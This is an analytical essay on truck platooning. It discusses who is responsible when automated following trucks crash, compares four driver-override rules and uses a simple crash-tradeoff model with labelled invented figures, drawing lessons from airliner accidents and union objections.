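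The problem is then more that the law and the user manual assign responsibility to the wrong person than that nobody is responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective, and divides it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Would an earlier takeover have helped?

An earlier request might have prevented the crash. Suppose the trucks are 17 metres long and 15 metres apart, and the lead driver starts to swerve 50 metres before the roadworks. The following truck is then 82 metres from the roadworks, so a request at that moment would give its driver 4.1 seconds instead of 1.5. If the driver started braking within about 2 seconds, the truck could stop in time. A driver who took 2.5 seconds, the average for attentive truck drivers answering a routine request, would still hit the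 roadworks at about 32 km/h.

The following driver could also have braked without waiting for a request. From 200 metres away, braking at only 2 m/s² would have stopped the truck with 100 metres to spare. But the driver had no particular reason to brake, because the lead driver might have been about to change lanes smoothly. Nobody had told the following driver that the lead driver was relying on the automation. Drivers who overrode the system at every set of roadworks would usually do so unnecessarily, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin warn that unnecessary overrides can cause crashes.

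Whether the following driver bears any blame therefore depends on what the driver knew. If training had covered the danger of a late swerve and the driver still stayed close on the approach, the driver would bear some responsibility because of that choice, as the drunk driver does. Without such training, responsibility would lie with the designer or operator who failed to provide it.

A better solution is to dissolve the platoon before the roadworks, as the permit for Germany's A9 trial required. At 72 km/h, opening the gap as gently as in the earlier example would take about 18 seconds and 335 metres. If the roadworks were not on the system's map, the lead driver, who has the clearest view, would have to start dissolving the platoon.

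### Losing control without a crash

Drivers can also lose meaningful control even when they have time to act. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) imagine a lead driver called John taking a platoon from Eindhoven to the port of Rotterdam. John dislikes the signposted exit and plans to use the next one, but tells nobody. Some following drivers notice in time, grab the wheel and take the correct exit. The rest follow John and end up stuck in a provincial town, and the company's chief executive fires every driver who arrives late.

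The chief executive argues that each driver only had to turn the wheel. Calvert and colleagues reply that the trucks responded to the drivers' immediate intentions, such as steering left, but not to their longer-term plan of reaching the port. They conclude that even the drivers who took the right exit were not in meaningful control, because they took it only by noticing in time.

That verdict is debatable, since noticing a mistake and correcting it is a normal part of controlling a vehicle. But the case shows that a driver can keep every control in the cab and still have the truck follow somebody else's plan. The case also suggests that more automation could give drivers more control, because a truck that knew its driver's destination could have left the motorway by itself.

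### Can a designer use the theory?

A designer cannot get a minimum gap or warning time from tracking and tracing alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how well a system must respond, and to whose reasons, because they think the answers depend on the setting. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to clear up an ambiguity in the theory to make it easier to apply. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) still acknowledges that the concept gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems.

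The theory can still rule out some designs before a crash. If a driver is the only backup, tracing requires that the driver be able to act, so the time available must be at least the takeover time plus the manoeuvre time. The work-zone platoon failed this test from the start of the trip. Calvert and colleagues likewise observe that meaningful control was already missing before the crash, though this might have gone unnoticed.

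The numbers have to come from experiments, and someone still has to decide how many drivers the design should cover, because the theory gives no reason to stop at 95% rather than 99%. To cover 95% of the takeovers in Zhang's first experiment, a system in a truck travelling at 20 metres per second would have to ask the driver to take over about 210 metres before the roadworks, allowing 170 metres for the takeover and 40 for hard braking. Covering the remaining 5% would require more distance.

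Researchers have begun to test for meaningful control directly. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people in a driving simulator supervise a car whose automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. People who reacted more slowly tended to rate their control higher, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The group was small and drawn from one university, but the result suggests that platoon drivers' reports of feeling in control may be poor evidence that they are.

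*CARE-Drive* (2026) addresses tracking in the AI model, with a method for checking whether the model's driving decisions change when it receives explicit human reasons. A model could do well on this check and still hand control to the driver 1.5 seconds before a crash.

### What the platooning papers recommend

The most important recommendation in the 2018 paper is that following drivers should not be responsible for how their trucks move while platooning, because they could not physically control them in an emergency. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the lead driver should be responsible for sudden evasive action, since that driver has a better chance to intervene. Their own later case shows a weakness in this idea, because the lead driver successfully avoided the roadworks but left the following trucks heading for them.

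They also want the lead driver to be informed about the state of the other trucks and drivers, and following drivers to get updates before they have to take over. Each truck should respond to as many relevant human reasons as possible, and should follow the lead driver only while the lead driver's plans are compatible with its own driver's. This rule would have solved the problem with John's exit. It is less helpful when two good reasons conflict, for example when a following driver wants to brake hard and the driver behind needs room to stop.

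By 2021, the emphasis had moved towards backup systems. Calvert and colleagues recommend that a truck should be able to keep driving safely even after leaving its operational design domain, because an emergency stop or a move to the hard shoulder is not always possible. They also ask for consistent definitions of where platoons can operate, and for road authorities to keep layouts and lane markings consistent. For drivers, they recommend intensive training modelled on that of airline pilots.

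Of these measures, only the backup would have saved the trucks in the work-zone case once the swerve had begun. Training might have led the lead driver to act sooner, but 30 metres would still have been too short for the truck behind.

### Who should pay?

Strict liability would settle who pays for a crash without settling who is to blame, because the liable party must compensate victims even if nobody proves fault. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin favour making all users of autonomous vehicles share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. Users knowingly take part in an activity that puts others at risk, so it is fair for them to contribute even if they have done nothing wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are more cautious about manufacturers, since full liability might discourage companies from developing the technology, while full protection from liability would remove a reason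 to make it safer.

The argument for sharing costs relies on users taking similar risks, which is doubtful for platoons. One operator might run trucks 15 metres apart on worn tyres while another keeps them 35 metres apart. If both paid the same premium, the careful operator would subsidise the other. Premiums would have to depend on the gap and the condition of the brakes and tyres.

Liability could then influence the choice of gap. Increasing the headway from 0.6 to 1.5 seconds costs about €1,200 a year in fuel per truck, by the earlier estimate. If a serious crash cost the operator €1 million, the longer gap would pay for itself by preventing one such crash in about 830 years of truck operation. An operator who could leave liability with the driver would not have this incentive to choose the longer gap. The manufacturer should also carry part of the liability, because it sets the shortest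 gap the system allows and decides how the handover works.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to relying on new liability rules alone, because such rules can compensate victims without changing how engineers and managers understand their own duties. Their objection is a good reason to combine liability rules with training and design reviews, but the rules are still necessary because victims need compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame.

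According to Calvert and colleagues, Simpson and Müller would accept some responsibility gaps if the technology brought large enough benefits. Simpson and Müller compare such gaps to the occasional unpredictable collapse of a building or bridge. The comparison does not fit the work-zone crash, which was easy to predict from the speed and the distance.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defend autonomous cars on the assumption that they would save lives, and only if they put no identifiable group at higher risk. The main benefit of a short gap between trucks, by contrast, is the money saved on fuel, which goes to the operator. In the work-zone case, the people most at risk include the road workers, who gain nothing from the short gap.

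## Should the driver always have the final say?

A following driver should always be able to brake. The case for letting the accelerator or steering wheel override the automation at a 15-metre gap is much weaker. Braking can make a crash less severe when the automation fails, but pressing the accelerator by mistake can create a danger. Braking is risky too, because a driver who brakes hard by mistake may be hit by the truck behind.

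### Four possible rules

#### Full override: every input takes effect at once

The driver may be the only one who knows that the automation is wrong, and a faulty controller can't be relied on to determine whether the driver should correct it. Full override is also easy to learn, because the pedals work as they do in any other truck.

The trailing truck worked this way in the Navistar demonstration that CCJ described. ENSEMBLE's Support Function is similar but keeps longer gaps. According to a presentation on the project, a driver can leave the platoon by pressing a button, pressing the brake or steering out of the line.

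#### Brake priority: braking takes effect at once, but software checks the other inputs

Braking moves a following truck away from the trailer ahead, but accelerating moves it closer, and a sudden turn can put it in the next lane. A truck 2.6 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 45 centimetres of room on each side, and a firm turn crosses that in about 0.7 seconds. Brake priority therefore limits acceleration and steering, the inputs most likely to cause a crash, and leaves braking, the most useful input, unrestricted.

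No published platoon design appears to use this rule. The most similar existing measures are UN Regulation 157, which lets a system suppress a driver's input that is about to cause a collision, and the flight-envelope protection in Airbus aircraft.

The rule could prevent drivers from overriding false emergency braking. Mascalchi and colleagues specify that the driver can override it, and the natural way to do so is to press the accelerator. But software that has mistaken a road sign for a stopped car would also reject the accelerator input as dangerous. It would need a second source of evidence, such as radio data showing that the truck ahead is not braking. ENSEMBLE already requires confirmation from an additional sensor before its optional harder braking.

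#### Gap first: the system makes room before it returns control

Opening the gap first gives drivers control only when they have enough room to use it. It also makes a hasty decision less dangerous, because the truck just begins to drop back gently.

Peloton used this order for planned separations. According to Lockridge, both drivers had to agree to start platooning, the lead driver by pressing "All Clear" and the following driver by then pressing "Start", but either could end it alone. A strict version of the rule would make the driver wait even to brake, whereas Peloton's patent application allowed the driver's braking to add to the automatic braking.

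#### Lead only: nobody in a following truck can intervene

If a following driver can't react in time, letting that driver override the system may add mistakes without preventing any crashes. Having one person guide the platoon also prevents conflicting commands from different drivers.

ENSEMBLE proposed this for its Autonomous Function. One benefit it lists is that safety in the following trucks would no longer depend on driver behaviour. Japan's 2021 platoon put the rule into practice, with nobody in the driver's seat of the following trucks. The automation must then handle every sudden failure, including those the lead driver cannot see.

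### How the rules handle the same four events

Suppose three trucks are travelling at 80 km/h, 15 metres apart, and each event involves the middle truck. The table uses the strict version of gap first.

| Event | Full override | Brake priority | Gap first | Lead only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver foresees a cut-in | Driver opens the gap quickly | Driver opens the gap quickly | System opens the gap more slowly | Driver must wait for the system or the lead driver |
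| A false alarm makes the driver brake | Truck brakes, perhaps hard | Truck brakes, perhaps hard | Truck drops back gently | Nothing happens |
| The system fails to brake | Driver can brake, perhaps too late | Driver can brake, perhaps too late | Driver cannot brake | Only backup equipment can help |
| The driver touches the accelerator by accident | Automation may switch off | System limits the input | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

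#### A foreseen cut-in

If the middle driver sees a car edging towards the gap and brakes at 1 m/s² for five seconds, the gap grows from 15 to 27.5 metres. The truck is then travelling at 62 km/h with a headway of 1.6 seconds, which a human can manage. Mascalchi and colleagues limit deceleration to 0.5 m/s² when the system widens a gap, so a gap-first approach would add only about 6 metres in the same time.

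The gentler manoeuvre is easier on the truck behind and any traffic following it, but it may leave too little room for the car. Under the lead-only rule, the person with the best view of the car might have no way to respond. A button for requesting more space from the system would solve most of this problem without giving the following driver direct control.

#### A false alarm

A brief mistake is usually harmless to the rest of the platoon. If the middle driver brakes at 5 m/s² for one second, that truck slows by 18 km/h. A third truck that brakes equally hard after 0.2 seconds loses only 1 metre of its gap. A human driver behind the platoon who reacts after 1.5 seconds loses 7.5 metres.

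The danger comes when the driver keeps braking. If the middle truck brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² and the third truck can manage only 5 m/s², the third truck hits it at about 32 km/h. ENSEMBLE's automation is not allowed to brake harder than it needs to keep the selected gap, partly to protect traffic behind, but that limit does not apply to the driver.

The system could limit the middle truck's braking to 5 m/s² as well, so that the third truck could stop in time. But the middle truck would then need another 18.5 metres to stop, and its driver might be braking for a real hazard that the sensors have missed. The software cannot reliably distinguish this from unnecessary braking. It is safer to set the order of the trucks and the gaps between them before the trip, so that each truck can cope with hard braking by the one in front.

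#### A system that fails to brake

In the earlier hard-braking example, a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds still hits the trailer, but at 36 km/h instead of 48. That is a good reason to keep the brake pedal working even when the driver has almost no chance of avoiding the crash.

The driver has a better chance if the lead truck slows at only 2 m/s². Braking at 5 m/s² after 1.5 seconds would then use less than 4 metres of the 15-metre gap, and the driver could wait almost three seconds and still avoid a collision. People do not always brake within that time, and some drivers in Hager and colleagues' simulator crashed even after gentle braking.

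Strict gap first performs worst here because it relies on the failed system to make room. Lead only has the same weakness unless each truck has independent backup braking.

#### An accidental touch of the accelerator

A one-second touch of the accelerator that speeds the truck up at 0.3 m/s² closes the gap by only 15 centimetres. The greater danger is that the touch may switch off the automation without the driver noticing. According to CCJ, pressing any pedal switched it off in Navistar's truck. If the lead truck then braked, the driver would expect the automation to respond.

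A full-override system could avoid this by resuming automatic control when the driver releases the accelerator, as ordinary cruise control usually does. An alarm would also help. The third truck gains a little room at first, but its safety depends partly on how the middle driver brakes.

Brake priority does as well as full override in the first three events and better in the fourth. It would lose this advantage if the software often rejected correct driver inputs, and nobody appears to have tested whether it does in a platoon.

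### When does override prevent more crashes than it causes?

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm with how common failures are and what each outcome costs. A simpler version works for override. Allowing override reduces the number of crashes if:

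M × c > O × k

M is the number of hazards the automation misses that would end in a crash if the driver did nothing, and c is the chance that the driver corrects one. O is the number of mistaken overrides, and k is the chance that one causes a crash. M and O must be counted over the same distance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a million kilometres the automation misses 10 hazards that would each cause a crash, and drivers correct 40% of them. Drivers also make 200 mistaken overrides, of which 1% cause a crash. Override then prevents four crashes and causes two. It would cause more crashes than it prevented if drivers corrected fewer than 20% of the missed hazards.

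Driver override can reduce the number of crashes but increase their total cost if the crashes it causes are more severe than those it prevents. Suppose override prevents four crashes and causes two, reducing the total from ten to eight. Each prevented crash would have cost €500,000, but each crash caused by an override costs €1.2 million because it is more likely to involve a car behind the platoon. Override then saves €2 million but adds €2.4 million in crash costs.

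A shorter gap changes every term:

| Term | Effect of a shorter gap | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazards (M) | More failures end in a crash, but fewer cars may cut in | No reliable rate |
| Chance of correction (c) | Falls sharply for sudden braking | Simulator results for particular events |
| Mistaken overrides (O) | May rise if the gap makes drivers uneasy | Total overrides in one road trial, not how many were mistakes |
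| Chance that a mistake causes a crash (k) | Rises, because every truck has less room | No reliable rate |
| Severity | Impact speeds may fall, because the trucks have less distance in which to build up a speed difference | Calculations, but no crash data from platoons |

The chance of correction, c, varies too much between experiments to be given a single value. Half of the participants in the Dutch experiment took over after a silent failure, while all 22 truck drivers in Zhang's test avoided a crash after a warning. If c fell to 10% in the invented example and nothing else changed, override would prevent one crash and cause two.

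Road trials provide little evidence about missed hazards. TNO (2023) reports no safety issues or near incidents during 20 test days with two trucks in the Netherlands. By the rule of three, a standard estimate for when no events are observed, the true rate could still be as high as one every six or seven days. Drivers in Germany's A9 trial overrode the system about 0.5 times per 1,000 km, but that rate does not separate mistaken overrides from necessary ones.

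The model also leaves out crashes that follow a successful correction. In a three-truck platoon, the middle driver may avoid the trailer ahead and still be hit from behind, so a full calculation would subtract those crashes from the benefit.

The model makes most sense when applied to each control separately. Drivers can use the brake to respond to many kinds of hazard that the system misses. A driver following at 15 metres has few reasons to accelerate, apart from countering false automatic braking, so even a few accidental presses of the accelerator could outweigh the benefit of allowing that override.

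### What two airliner accidents show

#### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) traces the crash to a series of events that began when the first officer accidentally triggered a lever on the throttles. This put the aircraft into go-around mode, which increases thrust so the aircraft can climb away from the runway. The crew then engaged the autopilot in that mode while still trying to land.

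The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend, which moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down. But the autopilot kept moving the horizontal stabiliser the other way to make the aircraft climb. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the conflict lasted about 30 seconds and the stabiliser had about three times the area of the elevators.

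The crew had no direct warning that the two were working against each other. When the autopilot disengaged, the stabiliser stayed at its nose-up limit. Automatic stall protection then increased thrust, which raised the nose further, and the aircraft eventually stalled.

A push of more than 15 kg on the control wheel would have disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode. Three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had involved similar conflicts. Airbus offered a modification in 1993 but classed it as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. After the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called for the autopilot to disconnect in any mode when the pilot made a specified input.

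The override at Nagoya was partial because the pilot controlled one surface while the automation controlled another. A truck could have a similar fault if the automation kept applying engine power while the driver braked, or if the truck accelerated to regain its set gap as soon as the driver released the pedal. Pressing the brake should therefore cancel any command to accelerate. It does not need to cancel automatic braking, which also slows the truck.

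#### US Airways Flight 1549

Flight-envelope protection restricts pilot inputs that would take an aircraft beyond safe limits, such as raising the nose until the wings stall. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 lost nearly all thrust after hitting geese and landed on the Hudson River. The captain had started a small auxiliary engine early on, which kept the electrical supply and these protections working. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome.

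The protection mattered because the captain was under severe stress. The aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below its lowest selectable speed during the last 200 feet, although he believed he had kept a safe margin. He could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, according to a passage from the accident report quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a pilots' forum discussion.

The same protection also weakened his attempt to raise the nose just before touchdown. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* describes it as having "inhibited the flare", the manoeuvre that softens a landing, with a margin of about 3.5 degrees remaining. The NTSB attributed the difficulty partly to the low airspeed and found that pilots would benefit from training on how the system can weaken their inputs.

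#### Where trucks differ

The two accidents support different parts of brake priority. Flight 140 is a reason to stop automation from counteracting a driver's inputs, and Flight 1549 is a reason to limit inputs that could make an emergency worse. Neither accident is enough to decide how a platoon should work.

The pilots at Nagoya had about half a minute in which disconnecting the autopilot could have helped, while a driver 15 metres behind a hard-braking truck may have 0.3 seconds to intervene. Pilots also normally have no other aircraft close behind them, so they can disconnect the automation without considering whether one behind can respond.

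Aircraft protection also requires an easier judgement. The A320's computers can compare the angle between the wings and the airflow with a known limit. A truck's system would have to estimate how hard two or three different trucks can brake, how much grip the road offers and whether the driver has seen something the sensors have missed.

### The objection to blame without control

Published union objections to platooning concern jobs and public safety more than override rules. *Platooning technology threatens teamster jobs*, from TDU, a reform group within the Teamsters union, warns that one driver could eventually operate three or more trucks. The Teamsters asked lawmakers at a US Senate hearing to consider the economic effects of mass deployment of autonomous vehicles, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine.

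Putting a driver only in the lead truck would confirm the fear about jobs, since the following trucks would need no drivers. But a job with an override pedal may be bad for the driver if its main purpose is to make the driver responsible. In Transport Topics' *Letters*, one reader objects that the second driver has a limited view, may lose track of the traffic and may feel falsely secure.

Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* how automating industrial plants can expand operators' problems instead of eliminating them, particularly when designers leave people responsible for abnormal conditions. A platoon driver who spends hours watching the system work has the same job as those operators but much less time to act.

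Supporters of platooning replied that the drivers still had a real role. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Veto of Truck Platooning Bill a Mistake, Says Industry Consultant* (2016) contrasts a Tesla crash in which Autopilot was in control with a platooning test in which both drivers steered. This is a fair reply about steering, but it does not answer the objection about following distance, because the automation controls the speed and the gap.

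Another reply is that a late veto can add risk. Lockridge (2016), in *Taking It Slow on the Road to Autonomous Trucks*, points to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After hours of automated flight, the autopilot switched off and the pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Lockridge draws on a popular book that attributes this mistake to the sudden change from relaxed monitoring to panicked attention. A startled truck driver might likewise swerve after the automation has already begun to brake correctly.

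But the system handed control to the Air France pilot without warning; he did not override a working system. The case is therefore a stronger argument against sudden handovers than against a driver's right to brake, and it supports the drivers' complaint as much as the reply to it.

Better records would help settle the disagreement. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed American truckers, supports mandatory testing and crash reporting for autonomous vehicles, according to Land Line. If platoon operators also had to report missed hazards and mistaken overrides, researchers could replace the invented numbers in the decision model with real ones.

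A company could let a following driver brake at any time without making the driver responsible for every failure. The manufacturer and operator would remain responsible for failures that left the driver no time to react. The driver would still be responsible for decisions made with time to think, such as staying in the platoon after seeing smoke from the trailer ahead.
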